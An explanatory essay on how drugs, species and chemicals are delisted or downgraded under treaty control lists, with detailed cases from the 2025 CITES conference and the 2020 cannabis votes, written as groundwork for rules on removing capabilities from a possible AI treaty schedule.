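# How items leave or move down treaty control lists, and what removing an AI capability should require

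## How treaty control lists work and how an item leaves them

A control schedule is a list, attached to a treaty, of the items the treaty controls. Some treaties call it an annex, an appendix or a control list. Treaties use such lists for drugs, wild species, hazardous chemicals and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Governments agree on the duties once, in the body of the treaty, then change the list as new items appear or the evidence about old ones changes. These treaties also have procedures for removing an item or moving it to a lighter level of control, and governments, scientists and campaigners disagree about how easy that should be.

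A treaty that listed dangerous AI capabilities would face the same disagreement. A capability can spread until controlling it achieves little, and defences against it can improve. As of October 2026, no treaty appears to contain a schedule of AI capabilities, so anyone writing rules for removing a capability from one has to draw on older lists, existing AI rules and treaty proposals.

Most of the experience with these lists comes from six regimes. Two are UN drug treaties. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) covers drugs with effects like those of cannabis, cocaine and opium, and governments added the Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) when amphetamine-type stimulants and other newer drugs appeared. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES, 1973) covers trade in wild animals and plants. The Rotterdam Convention (1998)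 covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) covers toxic chemicals and their precursors. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, 42 states coordinate their national export controls on arms and on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

### Why the lists exist and why they have levels

A treaty's control list is quicker to change than its main articles. Under the Rotterdam Convention, an amendment to the main articles takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have accepted it, and it binds only those that did. An amendment to Annex III, the list of controlled chemicals, binds every party from the date set in the decision (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014).

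Control lists have levels so that the restrictions can fit the item. Appendix I of CITES lists species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. Appendix II lists species that could become threatened if trade were unregulated, and Appendix III lists species for which a single country wants other countries' help in enforcing its own rules. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) describes the four schedules of the 1971 convention as a sliding scale of abuse risk, threat to public health and medical value, with Schedule I the strictest. In the 1961 convention, however, Schedule IV is the strictest. A drug in it is also in Schedule I, and a party that judges a ban the best way to protect public health must ban the drug for everything except research.

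Some listings have little to do with the item's own danger. The 1961 convention allows control of a substance that can be converted into a drug, a ground known as convertibility. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, which contains the criteria for changing the appendices, allows a species into Appendix II because enforcement officers could not tell it apart from a listed one. Evidence that such a substance is harmless, or that such a species is abundant, does not remove the reason for listing it.

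### What each level costs lawful users

Under the 1971 convention, a scientist who wants to work with a Schedule I substance needs a special licence or prior authorisation, and must work in an establishment that the government controls or has specifically approved. Records of each acquisition and use must be kept for at least two years. If the same substance were in Schedule II, it would be a prescription medicine, and the treaty would require a licence to make or sell it, a separate authorisation for every import and export, and transaction records, including from hospitals and pharmacies. For Schedule IV, the treaty requires a prescription and a trading licence, but only manufacturers, exporters and importers have to keep records, and only of total quantities. The differences between schedules can shrink even if no substance moves, as when the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) later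 extended import and export authorisations to Schedules III and IV, which UNODC notes.

The difference between Schedules I and II of the 1961 convention is smaller. Both require licences, trade authorisations and advance estimates of national need. According to UNODC, Schedule II drops the compulsory prescription, the pharmacist's duty to record each retail sale and the duty to keep retailers from overstocking. Moving a drug from Schedule I to II would therefore affect pharmacists more than manufacturers, and perhaps neither if national law kept the old rules.

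Moving a species down from Appendix I to Appendix II of CITES can reopen a commercial market. Trade in an Appendix I specimen requires both an export and an import permit, and the treaty forbids the import permit if the use is primarily commercial. An Appendix II specimen needs only the export permit, which depends on advice from a national scientific authority that the export will not harm the species' survival.

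The Rotterdam Convention has a single level of listing, which does not ban a chemical. Each party has nine months to state whether it will accept imports of the chemical, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision. According to the text from the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, a party that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a domestic producer.

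### The five steps of removal

For an item to leave a treaty control list, someone must propose its removal and someone must assess the evidence. A body must then decide whether the item meets the test for removal, and that decision must take effect.

Under all five treaties, any party may propose removing an item, and under the two drug conventions the World Health Organization (WHO) may as well. The Rotterdam Convention requires the party to submit information that was not available when the parties listed the chemical. On a plain reading of Article 9, a government therefore cannot get a chemical removed just by arguing that its predecessors misread the evidence they had.

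The assessor's power varies far more. Under the 1961 convention, a change goes to a vote only if WHO recommends it. WHO acts on the advice of its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, whose full scientific assessment of a drug is called a critical review. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, can only accept or reject the change that WHO recommends.

*Coca Chronicles #5*, which Walsh and Jelsma wrote before the Expert Committee met on the coca leaf in October 2025, calls this a potential Catch-22. A WHO official had explained that the committee judges health effects and that the Commission may weigh human rights and other factors when it votes. But if the committee found that coca should stay where it was, the Commission would never vote. WOLA, the advocacy group that published the piece, wants the listing changed, but the procedural point follows from Article 3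 of the convention, whatever one thinks of coca. Walsh and Jelsma also point to a partial way round the problem. Any party can ask ECOSOC to review a Commission decision, which ECOSOC may then confirm, alter or reverse, but the Commission must first have made one.

The 1971 convention gives the Commission more discretion. WHO's assessment is final on medical and scientific matters, but the Commission also considers economic, social, legal and administrative factors. It may delist a substance against WHO's advice or keep one that WHO recommends delisting. Under CITES, no scientific body can stop a proposal from reaching a vote. The Secretariat consults the other parties and interested organisations and passes on their replies.

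Neither drug convention has a separate test for removal. To add a substance under the 1961 convention, WHO must find that it is liable to abuse and ill effects similar to those of drugs already in Schedule I or II, or that it can be converted into one. The paragraph on deletion mentions only WHO's recommendation. The listing test in the 1971 convention has two parts. First, the substance must be able to produce either dependence together with defined effects on the central nervous system, or abuse and ill effects like those of a listed substance. Second, there must be enough evidence that its actual or likely abuse is a public health and social problem that warrants international control. For deletion, WHO supplies "new findings" and the Commission "may" act on them, so the Commission has no duty to remove a substance that fails the listing test. The Rotterdam text, by contrast, ties removal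 to the criteria for listing. Under CITES, a species must fail the criteria for its appendix and also meet extra conditions, called precautionary measures, before its protection is reduced.

Treaties differ in how many votes it takes to change a list. The 1961 convention requires a simple majority of members present and voting, not counting abstentions. If all 53 members vote, a proposal needs 27 votes; if six are absent or abstain, Walsh and Jelsma calculate, it needs 24. The 1971 convention requires two-thirds of the whole membership, which is 36 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. A proposal with 30 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions would pass under the 1961 convention but fail under the 1971 convention. The Commission's 27-to-25 vote on cannabis in 2020, taken under the 1961 rules, would have been nine votes short under the 1971 rules. Article XV of the *CITES Convention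 (1973, as amended)* requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a single party can block any change to the list.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change that the Executive Council recommends goes through unless a state objects within 90 days. Russia objected to one recommended addition to the schedules in 2019 and Burundi to another. CBW Events (2019) reported that the two proposals then had to go to the full conference, for a vote if necessary. A removal would follow the same procedure.

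Treaty opt-outs mainly protect states from heavier controls. A party to the 1971 convention can give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from fully applying a new listing or a move to a stricter schedule, but a minimum set of controls still binds it. Deletions have no such opt-out and don't need one, because a party may always keep stricter rules at home. A deletion does, however, end other parties' duty to respect that party's import ban on the substance. While a substance is in Schedule II, III or IV, a party can announce that it prohibits imports, and every other party must then stop exporting the substance to it.

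| Regime | Who may propose | Who assesses | Test for removal | Who decides | Effect and opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 convention | Any party; WHO | WHO | None separate; WHO must recommend it | Commission, simple majority of those voting | On receipt of notice; no opt-out |
| 1971 convention | Any party; WHO | WHO, final on medical and scientific matters | None separate; new WHO findings plus social, economic and other factors | Commission, two-thirds of all members | After 180 days; opt-out only from tightening |
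| CITES | Any party | Secretariat consults parties and interested bodies | Criteria no longer met, plus precautionary measures | Conference, two-thirds of those voting | After 90 days; reservations allowed |
| Rotterdam Convention | Any party with new information | Chemical Review Committee | Listing criteria no longer met | Conference, by consensus | Date set in the decision; no reservations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | Director-General, then Executive Council | Guidelines on toxicity, weapons use and lawful use | No objection in 90 days; otherwise the conference, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Normally after 180 days; binds all parties |
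| Wassenaar Arrangement | Any participating state | National experts | Military importance, availability elsewhere, feasibility of control | Participating states, by consensus | When each state changes its own rules |

### Four ways to relax a control

Delisting removes an item from the schedule. Downgrading keeps it listed but moves it to a level with lighter controls, which CITES calls downlisting. The Rotterdam Convention has only one level, so its items cannot be downgraded.

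A third way is to leave the item where it is and exempt a use or a preparation (a mixture or dosage form that contains the drug). Under the 1971 convention, a government can exempt a preparation on its own if the preparation carries a negligible risk of abuse and nobody could readily recover a harmful quantity of the drug from it. The exemption can lift many of the controls within that government's territory, but manufacturing licences, inspection of manufacturers and certain other duties remain. Schedule I substances do not qualify. Although one government can grant the exemption, ending it takes an assessment by WHO and a two-thirds vote of the Commission. Under the 1961 convention, a preparation can reach the lighter Schedule III only through WHO and the Commission. CITES exempts by origin, treating Appendix I animals bred in captivity for commerce as if they were in Appendix II.

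The last way is to raise a numerical threshold. The Wassenaar list defines controlled computers by processing speed, and the participating states have repeatedly raised the figure as ordinary computers became faster. CITES has export quotas, and a party that wants a larger one under Resolution Conf. 9.24 must submit a proposal to the next conference. The item's name stays on the list, so a count of delistings does not include these relaxations.

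### Two errors and five views

The parties can go wrong by removing an item too early or by keeping it too long. Early removal hurts people who become dependent on a drug, or a wild population that traders start to harvest again, and the damage to a species may be permanent. The error is easier to repair for drugs, though the speed depends on the convention. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can order provisional controls while it considers a new listing, whereas under the 1971 convention governments need only examine the possibility of applying them.

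Keeping an item on a list too long harms the patients, researchers, traders and traditional communities who use it lawfully. The preamble to the 1971 convention calls medical and scientific use "indispensable" and warns against unduly restricting it. Walsh and Jelsma report that members of WHO's own committee suggested in 1992 that the social problems caused by banning traditional plant products might outweigh any health benefit. Such harm is harder to see than a death from a newly released drug, which can be blamed on a decision, because there is no record of the clinical trials that nobody started due to the licensing rules.

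A list's default determines which kind of error results when the parties do nothing. Under default persistence, which all five treaties use, a listing stays in force until the parties decide to end it, so neglect keeps obsolete items under control. Under default expiry, also called a sunset clause, a listing ends on a set date unless the parties renew it, so neglect can release something dangerous.

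There are five views on how removal should work. Some people want removal to be harder than listing, because the harm from removing an item too early may be impossible to undo. Others want the same scientific test for listing and removal, so that an item stays on the list only if it would qualify today. A third group wants every control to expire unless the parties renew it, so that those who want to keep a control have to make the case for it. A fourth group would keep listings in force but require the parties to re-examine each one at fixed intervals. A fifth group would relax controls on stated conditions, with snapback, meaning that the control returns without a new decision if the conditions are not met.

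## The view that removal should be harder than listing

People who want removal to be harder than listing start by arguing that removing an item too early is harder to correct than keeping it listed too long. A later CITES conference can lift a trade ban that has lasted too long, but a new ban may not save a species that hunters or collectors have depleted after an early removal. A new ban also takes time, because the *CITES Convention (1973, as amended)* requires parties to submit proposals at least 150 days before a conference, and conferences meet only every two or three years.

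Evidence of recovery is often thin as well. In comments on a draft revision of the CITES listing criteria, SSN (2019), a network of wildlife groups, noted how often reviewers mentioned information that was missing or hard to collect, and called this "a powerful argument for a strong precautionary approach". But missing information alone is just as good a reason to doubt the original listing. It favours keeping the control only if removing protection from a threatened species is a worse mistake than keeping it for a species that doesn't need it, so the argument from weak data depends on the argument from irreversible harm.

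Good data may not settle the matter either, because a species can look safe only because the control works. Suppose surveys show a parrot population growing by 300 birds a year under a trade ban. If trappers would take 100 birds a year once trade opened, the population would keep growing. If they would take 500, it would shrink by 200 a year. The surveys can't distinguish these cases because they measure the population with the ban in place. To do that, the parties need evidence about demand, enforcement and what the range states (the countries where the species lives in the wild) would do without the treaty.

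A critic can reply that this reasoning could never justify removing anything, because a falling population is taken as evidence that the species needs the control and a rising one as evidence that the control is working. Supporters of stricter requirements for removal therefore have to specify what evidence they would accept, and Annex 4 of CITES Resolution Conf. 9.24 is a detailed attempt to do so.

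### What Annex 4 requires

The parties revised Resolution Conf. 9.24 in 2013 and again in 2016. The ECOLEX treaty database's entry for CITES's *Criterios para enmendar los Apéndices I y II* (1994) lists the 2016 revision as active, and governments were still citing it at the conference in Samarkand in late 2025. The steps below come from the 2013 text, so anyone drafting a proposal should check the wording against the 2016 revision.

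In that text, CITES sets different standards of proof for adding and reducing protection. A species qualifies for Appendix II if the need to regulate trade is known or "can be inferred or projected". To move a species from Appendix I to Appendix II, the parties need "sufficient data" to show that it no longer meets the Appendix I criteria. A species meets those criteria if its wild population or range is small and there is a further risk factor, such as extreme fluctuations or continuing decline. It also meets them if its numbers have fallen markedly. A past fall counts if it could resume, so a species may still belong in Appendix I after its numbers have stabilised.

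Failing the Appendix I criteria is not enough for a transfer. The proposal must also satisfy one of three safeguards:

- There is no demand for the species in international trade, and the transfer is unlikely to stimulate trade in another Appendix I species or cause enforcement problems for it.
- Demand is likely, but the conference is satisfied that the range states apply the convention's rules, especially those on Appendix II exports, and enforce them.
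- The proposal includes an export quota or another special measure, and effective enforcement controls are in place.

Because the convention's definition of a species includes a geographically separate population, the first safeguard can protect the same animal in a neighbouring country as well as a different species. Ranching, in which people rear eggs or young animals taken from the wild, has a route to Appendix II under its own resolution.

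Annex 4 also restricts who may propose a transfer. If a party has entered a reservation exempting it from the species' listing, the conference will consider its proposal only if the party agrees to withdraw the reservation within 90 days of the change.

A species cannot normally go straight from Appendix I to no listing. It must first move to Appendix II, and any impact of trade must be monitored for at least two intervals between conferences. With one conference every three years, that is about six years. The next conference is due in Panama in 2028. If the following one takes place in 2031, a species that moved to Appendix II at the Samarkand conference could leave the lists that year at the earliest.

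The rule on deletion from Appendix II addresses the problem of the parrots. Under this rule, the parties should not delete a species if doing so would probably make it qualify for listing again in the near future. A government therefore has to forecast what would happen without the control, which healthy numbers under the control do not establish. The parties should also keep a species in Appendix II if, within the last two intervals between conferences, the Review of Significant Trade recommended action to improve its conservation status. That review examines whether countries are exporting Appendix II species at sustainable levels.

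Annex 4 advises against deleting a possibly extinct species from Appendix I if trade could affect it after a rediscovery, which implies that the parties may delete it if trade could not. In Samarkand, they deleted the Caribbean monk seal directly from Appendix I because it is probably extinct. The 2013 text requires a species to move to Appendix II before deletion and has no express exception for such a case, but monitoring trade in an extinct species would serve little purpose.

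All these rules are in a conference resolution, not the convention itself, so they cannot stop a vote. Each government judges for itself whether a proposal satisfies Annex 4.

### Why the parties replaced the Berne criteria

Removal was harder than listing from the start. At their first conference, in Berne in 1976, the parties adopted one resolution on adding species (Conf. 1.1) and another on deleting them (Conf. 1.2). The second required positive evidence that a species could withstand the trade that would follow its deletion. Many species had been in the appendices since 1973, before any criteria existed, so a government that wanted to remove one had to produce a kind of evidence that nobody had needed to list it.

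In 1992 the conference in Kyoto concluded that the Berne criteria were not an adequate basis for amending the appendices, according to CITES's *CoP12 Doc. 58*. Two years later, in Fort Lauderdale, the parties replaced them with Resolution Conf. 9.24, which set out biological criteria for Appendix I. These gave governments a more definite basis for debate than whether a species could withstand trade. Annex 4 of the resolution kept the extra burden on removal.

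The parties later softened the general instruction on uncertainty in CITES Resolution Conf. 9.24. The earlier wording required them to act in the best interest of the species' conservation whenever there was doubt. The 2013 revision keeps that duty and adds that measures must be "proportionate to the anticipated risks". A range state can use the addition to argue that a quota or marking system would deal with the risk and that a ban is excessive. In its comments on a draft revision, SSN preferred the resolution's precautionary language to the draft's.

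### The relaxations proposed in Samarkand

Governments applied these rules to a range of proposals in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025. The committee votes below come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025) and its daily report, *CITES CoP20 Highlights* (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, 2025). The third column gives two-thirds of the combined votes for and against, rounded up, because abstentions do not count.

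| Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontebok: delete from Appendix II | No count reported | – | Adopted |
| Parlatore's podocarp: move from Appendix I to II | 69–38–18 | 72 | Failed in committee, then adopted by consensus |
| Saiga: exempt Kazakhstan from the zero export quota | 111–7–14 | 79 | Adopted with conditions |
| Peregrine falcon: move from Appendix I to II | 61–74–7 | 90 | Rejected |
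| Giraffe: delete eight countries' populations from Appendix II | 49–48–38 | 65 | Rejected |
| Red doussié (a timber tree): delete six countries' populations from Appendix II | 49–56–24 | 70 | Rejected |
| African padauk (a timber tree): delete seven countries' populations from Appendix II | 51–57–20 | 72 | Rejected |
| Southern white rhino: allow Namibia limited trade, including horn | 31–70–18 | 68 | Rejected |
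| South-western black rhino: move to Appendix II and allow horn sales | 28–80–9 | 72 | Rejected |

The parties also moved the Guadalupe fur seal down to Appendix II and rejected Namibia's request to sell ivory.

The bontebok, an antelope that lives wild only in South Africa, was the easiest case. According to a summary by the Belgian CITES authority, published by the tropical timber association ATIBT, its population had grown strongly under national management and international trade no longer threatened it. If that is right, South Africa's own measures were protecting the animal and CITES was adding little. The deletion also couldn't expose another country's wild bontebok to poaching, because no other country has any.

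Argentina had a weaker scientific case for Parlatore's podocarp, a South American conifer. The United States objected that information on the Bolivian population was missing and that Argentina had not followed the periodic review process. Argentina had already offered to add a zero export quota for wild-taken specimens traded commercially, and Bolivia argued that this would allow time for population studies. TRAFFIC, which monitors wildlife trade, supported the amended proposal, speaking also for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The proposal fell three votes short in committee. Two days after the committee stage ended, Argentina brought the proposal back to the full conference with the same zero quota, and nobody blocked it.

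The podocarp moved to Appendix II with a zero quota on commercial exports from the wild. When other governments proposed a zero quota for wild giant guitarfish, which were already in Appendix II, opponents including Canada, Japan and China argued that this would in effect put the fish in Appendix I. By the same reasoning, commercial trade in wild podocarp remains under something close to an Appendix I ban. The zero quota also limits what the parties can learn before a deletion. The required time in Appendix II is meant to reveal the impact of trade, but if the quota stays at zero, two intervals could pass with no legal commercial exports of wild podocarp to monitor. Bolivia's studies could show how many trees there are without showing how many of them loggers would cut for export.

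The parties disagreed about how much gaps in the data on the peregrine falcon should matter. Canada and its supporters argued that the bird no longer met the biological criteria for Appendix I. The European Union, Argentina and others answered that global data were insufficient to justify a transfer. BirdLife International, a bird conservation group, acknowledged that some figures behind the 2021 IUCN Red List assessment were poor but maintained that current data still pointed to "least concern", the Red List's category for species at low risk. The proposal failed even though Canada accepted a zero quota for commercial trade in wild-taken birds. Canada had made the same proposal for the 2016 conference, when the *Table of Recommendations on Proposals* (2021) from IWMC, a group that favours wildlife use, called it "entirely in accordance" with Annex 4.

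Uncertainty helped to get the striped hyena listed. Tajikistan wanted it in Appendix I, but critics argued that the species did not meet the criteria, and the committee refused. Tajikistan then proposed Appendix II, partly so that range states could gather data on the effects of trade, and the conference agreed by consensus. The same two-thirds rule governed the falcon and hyena decisions, yet incomplete data helped to keep the falcon under strict control, while the need for more data was a reason to list the hyena. A precautionary policy should produce this result, but it means that a poorly studied species can enter the lists more easily than it can move down them.

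The giraffe and timber proposals faced a different problem, because each would have removed some countries' populations from Appendix II and left the rest listed. Resolution Conf. 9.24 advises parties not to permit such a split normally, because officers must then tell listed and unlisted specimens of the same species apart. IFAW, an animal welfare group, praised the giraffe's range states for their work but argued that nobody could tell which population a traded bone came from. More giraffes in Namibia or South Africa would not answer this objection, though a reliable way of tracing bones might. Central African governments claimed that better identification technology had solved the problem for padauk, but opponents replied that many countries lacked access to it.

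### What changed for the saiga

The saiga, an antelope of the Central Asian steppe, has been in Appendix II since 1995. In 2019 the parties set a zero quota on commercial exports of wild saiga, with unanimous support from the range states, according to Saiga Resource Centre's *Reflections on the CITES decision about the international saiga trade*. Kazakhstan asked the Samarkand conference to exempt its population, and it had strong evidence of recovery. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports a rise from 21,000 animals in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025, and the Times of Central Asia reports that the species moved from critically endangered to near threatened on the Red List in 2023. Kazakhstan's proposal also stated that numbers exceeded historical levels and that saigas were competing with farmers for forage.

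Reports of the result conflict. Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20* reported that the saiga was no longer on Appendix II and that Kazakhstan could export it without limit. WCS, a conservation group that opposed the change, reported a quota of 10,000 kilograms a year for three years in *CITES CoP20 Decision Allows International Trade in Saiga Horn* (2025).

Neither account matches the official wording. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026) reproduces that wording from the CITES Secretariat's notification of January 2026. The saiga stayed in Appendix II, and the parties amended only the annotation that contains the zero quota. A table from RVO (2026), the Dutch agency that handles CITES permits, shows the same. Kazakhstan may export up to 30 tons in total before the next conference. That equals three years of exports at the rate WCS gave, but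 there is no annual limit, so Kazakhstan could in principle ship all of it in one year.

Kazakhstan may trade only whole, government-owned horns that originate in the country and carry traceable marks. Before trade starts, the Secretariat and Kazakhstan must verify, in consultation with the CITES Standing Committee, that controls and tracing systems are working in Kazakhstan and its trade partners. Kazakhstan must also supervise the first shipment to each new partner. The parties will review the trade at the 2028 conference, and any further trade will depend on a revised proposal.

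The saiga did not change appendix, so Annex 4's specific tests for transfer and deletion did not apply. Annex 4's general duty to act proportionately still applied, and the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom negotiated the added safeguards with Kazakhstan. The herd is large enough that 30 tons of horn would be unlikely to endanger Kazakhstan's own saigas. It is harder to determine whether the recovery depended on the zero quota, because the count starts in 2003, 16 years before the parties imposed the quota, and Kazakhstan was also reducing poaching and setting aside land for conservation.

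The greater risk is to saigas elsewhere. Mongolia, which has far fewer saigas than Kazakhstan, opposed the proposal. Its delegation pointed out that customs officers cannot tell Kazakh horn from Mongolian horn, according to Robin des Bois' *Review of Saturday, November 29, 2025* (2025). Marking legal horns would help officers at the border, but people who start buying horn legally may later buy it unmarked, and counting saigas in Kazakhstan cannot show whether they will.

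### Whether a higher bar punishes successful conservation

Namibia and other governments with recovering wildlife object that under a stricter standard for removal, they pay for rangers and keep land for wild animals but are not rewarded with the right to trade when populations recover. Some parties in Samarkand called this "punishment", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, and argued that trade restrictions were supposed to last only until a population could support sustainable trade. Kazakhstan and Namibia both promised to spend the revenue from trade on conservation, saying that other funding for it was running out.

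The objection is stronger if it concerns the animals as well as the money. In CITES Resolution Conf. 17.9, on hunting trophies, the parties acknowledged that wildlife with an economic value, under controlled management, can attract investment and face less risk from other uses of the land. If a trade ban prevents a landowner from earning money from rhinos, the landowner may have a reason to replace them with cattle. Keeping a listing for too long could then contribute to the loss that a precautionary rule is supposed to prevent. Annex 4 provides no explicit way to weigh that possibility. CITES's *CoP19 Doc. 87.1*, a paper for the 2022 conference, criticizes the lack of a link between the criteria for changing the appendices and rural livelihoods, and notes that the parties rejected amendments to the criteria that China proposed in 2019.

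Defenders of a higher bar for removal reply that rewarding one country can harm others. Kenya, Benin and Niger argued in Samarkand that legal sales from healthy elephant and rhino populations would raise world demand and expose weaker populations to poachers. Some delegates blamed a legal ivory sale in 2008 for increased poaching, though others dispute how much it contributed. On this view, Namibia's success is real but does not settle whether it should sell horn, because Namibia would receive the revenue while other countries with rhinos would bear much of the risk.

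The reply gives a good reason to examine effects abroad, but it does not explain all the decisions in Samarkand. Namibia also proposed limits for the white rhino, with verified trading partners and no more than 200 kilograms a year, but it won less than a third of the votes cast for or against. Kazakhstan was allowed to sell 30 tons of saiga horn even though Mongolia objected. Rhino horn may carry a greater risk of poaching, and Kazakhstan's herd had grown far more, but neither Annex 4 nor the debate established how large a recovery must be, or how low the risk to other countries must be, before trade can resume. A government deciding whether to invest in a recovery cannot tell from these decisions what it would have to prove.

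The European Union (2019), in its position for that year's conference, wanted both to take account of what CITES controls contribute to a species' status and to acknowledge countries that had carried out effective conservation. These aims can conflict when a range state asks to trade, because continued controls cost it revenue, while other governments can acknowledge its work at no cost to themselves. In Samarkand, Zimbabwe, with Zambia's support, called for a dialogue on financing rhino conservation. If other governments paid part of that cost, they could insist on strong evidence before reopening trade without leaving the country that protected the animals to absorb the lost revenue alone.

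## The view that the same scientific test should apply in both directions

Suppose two drugs have the same effects, risk of dependence and medical uses, but governments listed one in 1961 and the other has just come onto the market. If WHO would not recommend listing the new drug, the old one differs only in its listing date, which is not evidence of how dangerous it is. People who want one test for listing and removal conclude that keeping the old drug listed needs a reason other than the fact that it is already listed.

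Supporters of this view can accept that there are sometimes reasons to make removal harder than listing. A drug may be rarely abused because it is controlled, just as a parrot population may be growing because trade in it is banned. Removal may also force governments to make burdensome changes to national law. But supporters think someone has to state the reason and show that it holds for the drug in question. A general rule that removal must be harder than listing also covers drugs for which no such reason exists.

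A well-written test can deal with the parrot problem by covering what is likely to happen as well as what is happening now. Under the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, WHO considers whether a substance "is being or is likely to be abused" on a scale that warrants international control. For a drug already under control, judging likely abuse means forecasting what people would do without the control, so a low rate of abuse today is not enough to show that the drug no longer meets the test for control.

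People can agree on the criteria and still disagree about the standard of proof. CITES requires stronger evidence for reducing protection than for adding it, with good reason, because extinction can't be reversed. The case for this asymmetry is weaker for drugs, because the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can list a substance again if removing it causes harm, although some people may have become dependent on it by then.

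### How a drug moves to a lighter schedule

A change begins when a party or WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General and supplies its evidence. The Secretary-General passes the notice to the parties, to the Commission and, if a party sent it, to WHO. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD) can then carry out a critical review. It considers the substance's medical usefulness, its liability for abuse and dependence, and the harm it does to public health and society, according to WHO's report on the committee's fortieth meeting. The committee advises WHO's Director-General, who sends a recommendation to the Secretary-General for the Commission to vote on.

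The 1971 convention allows the Commission to weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors alongside WHO's findings. A member can therefore accept that a drug is less harmful than its schedule implies and still vote against moving it, for example because customs officers could not tell it from a more dangerous drug. The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* lists no such factors; it provides that the Commission "may" make the change WHO recommends and does not specify grounds for refusing.

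Governments have not treated that omission as a limit. The 2019 cannabis recommendations mostly concerned the 1961 convention, yet in *U.S. Explanation of Vote on Changes in the Scope of Control* (2020), the American delegation thanked the chair for the Commission's two years of work on the "social, economic, administrative, and legal factors" relevant to them.

Neither convention's article on scheduling obliges members to give reasons for their votes. The 1971 convention requires two-thirds of all 53 members to approve a change, so 18 members can keep a drug where it is by voting no, abstaining or staying away. If a failed test is meant to put the burden on those who want to keep the listing, the rules would have to require them to give reasons.

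A party has 90 days under the 1961 convention, or 180 days under the 1971 convention, to ask ECOSOC to review the Commission's decision. The decision stands in the meantime.

### How cannabis came to be in the strictest schedule

A drug belongs in Schedule IV of the 1961 convention only if it meets both parts of a test specific to that schedule. WHO must find that the drug is particularly liable to abuse and to produce ill effects, and that it has no substantial medical advantages to offset this. Advantages that drugs outside Schedule IV also have do not count.

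Cannabis never had to pass this test, because governments put it in Schedules I and IV when they drew up the treaty. The United States told the Commission that they did so because cannabis seriously harmed public health and had no accepted medical use, and that the drafters understood it could leave Schedule IV if clinical trials later found such a use. Transform (2020), which campaigns for drug reform, instead traces the placement to decisions in the 1950s, which it attributes to racist and colonial attitudes rather than scientific evaluation.

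Whichever account is right, WHO's Expert Committee did not formally review cannabis for more than half a century after the original listing, as WHO (2019) told governments. The Commission asked for an updated report on cannabis in a 2009 resolution, and the critical review came nine years later. A drug proposed for Schedule IV after 1961 needed a finding from WHO before it could be added. Cannabis had been listed without such a finding but still needed one to be removed. Similarly, species that were in the CITES appendices from the start had to meet criteria for removal that nobody had applied when listing them.

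### What the Expert Committee found

The committee devoted its fortieth meeting, in 2018, to cannabis and its components, and completed the critical review at its forty-first that November. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Consideration of the notification from the World Health Organization concerning scheduling* (2020) reproduces its reasoning. The committee associated cannabis with impaired driving, dependence in people who use it daily or almost daily, and a higher risk of anxiety, depression and psychotic illness with long-term use. It considered regular use especially risky for the young.

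The committee then compared cannabis with the other drugs in Schedule IV, which include heroin and chemical relatives of fentanyl. It found that cannabis, unlike those drugs, does not carry a significant risk of death. It also found that some oral medicines made from cannabis help with certain kinds of pain and epilepsy, although robust evidence on medical use was limited. Cannabis therefore did not meet the criteria for Schedule IV.

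The committee still had to choose between Schedules I and II. It thought cannabis was less risky to health than most other drugs in Schedule I, but recommended Schedule I because so many people around the world had health problems from using it. That reason depends partly on the number of users, which is not in the 1961 convention's listing test. The test covers only whether a substance is liable to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to drugs already listed, or can be converted into one of them. A drug that does moderate harm to each of a great many users may well deserve strict control, but a government that wanted cannabis in Schedule II could fairly have objected that the committee was using a criterion the treaty does not contain.

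### The eight recommendations and the votes

WHO sent the Secretary-General eight linked recommendations in January 2019, too late for a three-month deadline that the Commission had set in 1982. In March 2019 the Commission postponed the vote to give governments more time, and in March 2020 it postponed the vote again. That summer and autumn, more than 600 participants from over 100 countries discussed the recommendations in online meetings. The Commission voted on 2 December 2020, two years after the critical review.

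The tallies below come from UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). THC is the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, and cannabidiol is a non-intoxicating component. The third column follows from the two conventions' voting rules.

| WHO recommendation | For–against–abstaining | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV (1961) | 27–25–1 | 27 | Adopted |
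| Add THC to Schedule I (1961) | 23–28–2 | 26 | Rejected |
| Delete THC from Schedule II (1971) | No vote | 36 | Fell with the previous item |
| Add six chemical relatives of THC to Schedule I (1961) | No vote | Over half of those voting | Fell with the THC proposal |
| Delete the six relatives from Schedule I (1971) | No vote | 36 | Fell with the THC proposal |
| Delete extracts and tinctures of cannabis from Schedule I (1961) | 24–27–2 | 26 | Rejected |
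| Add a footnote exempting cannabidiol preparations with no more than 0.2 per cent THC (1961) | 6–43–4 | 25 | Rejected |
| Add certain medicines containing THC to Schedule III (1961) | No roll call | Over half of those voting | Treated as rejected with the THC proposal |

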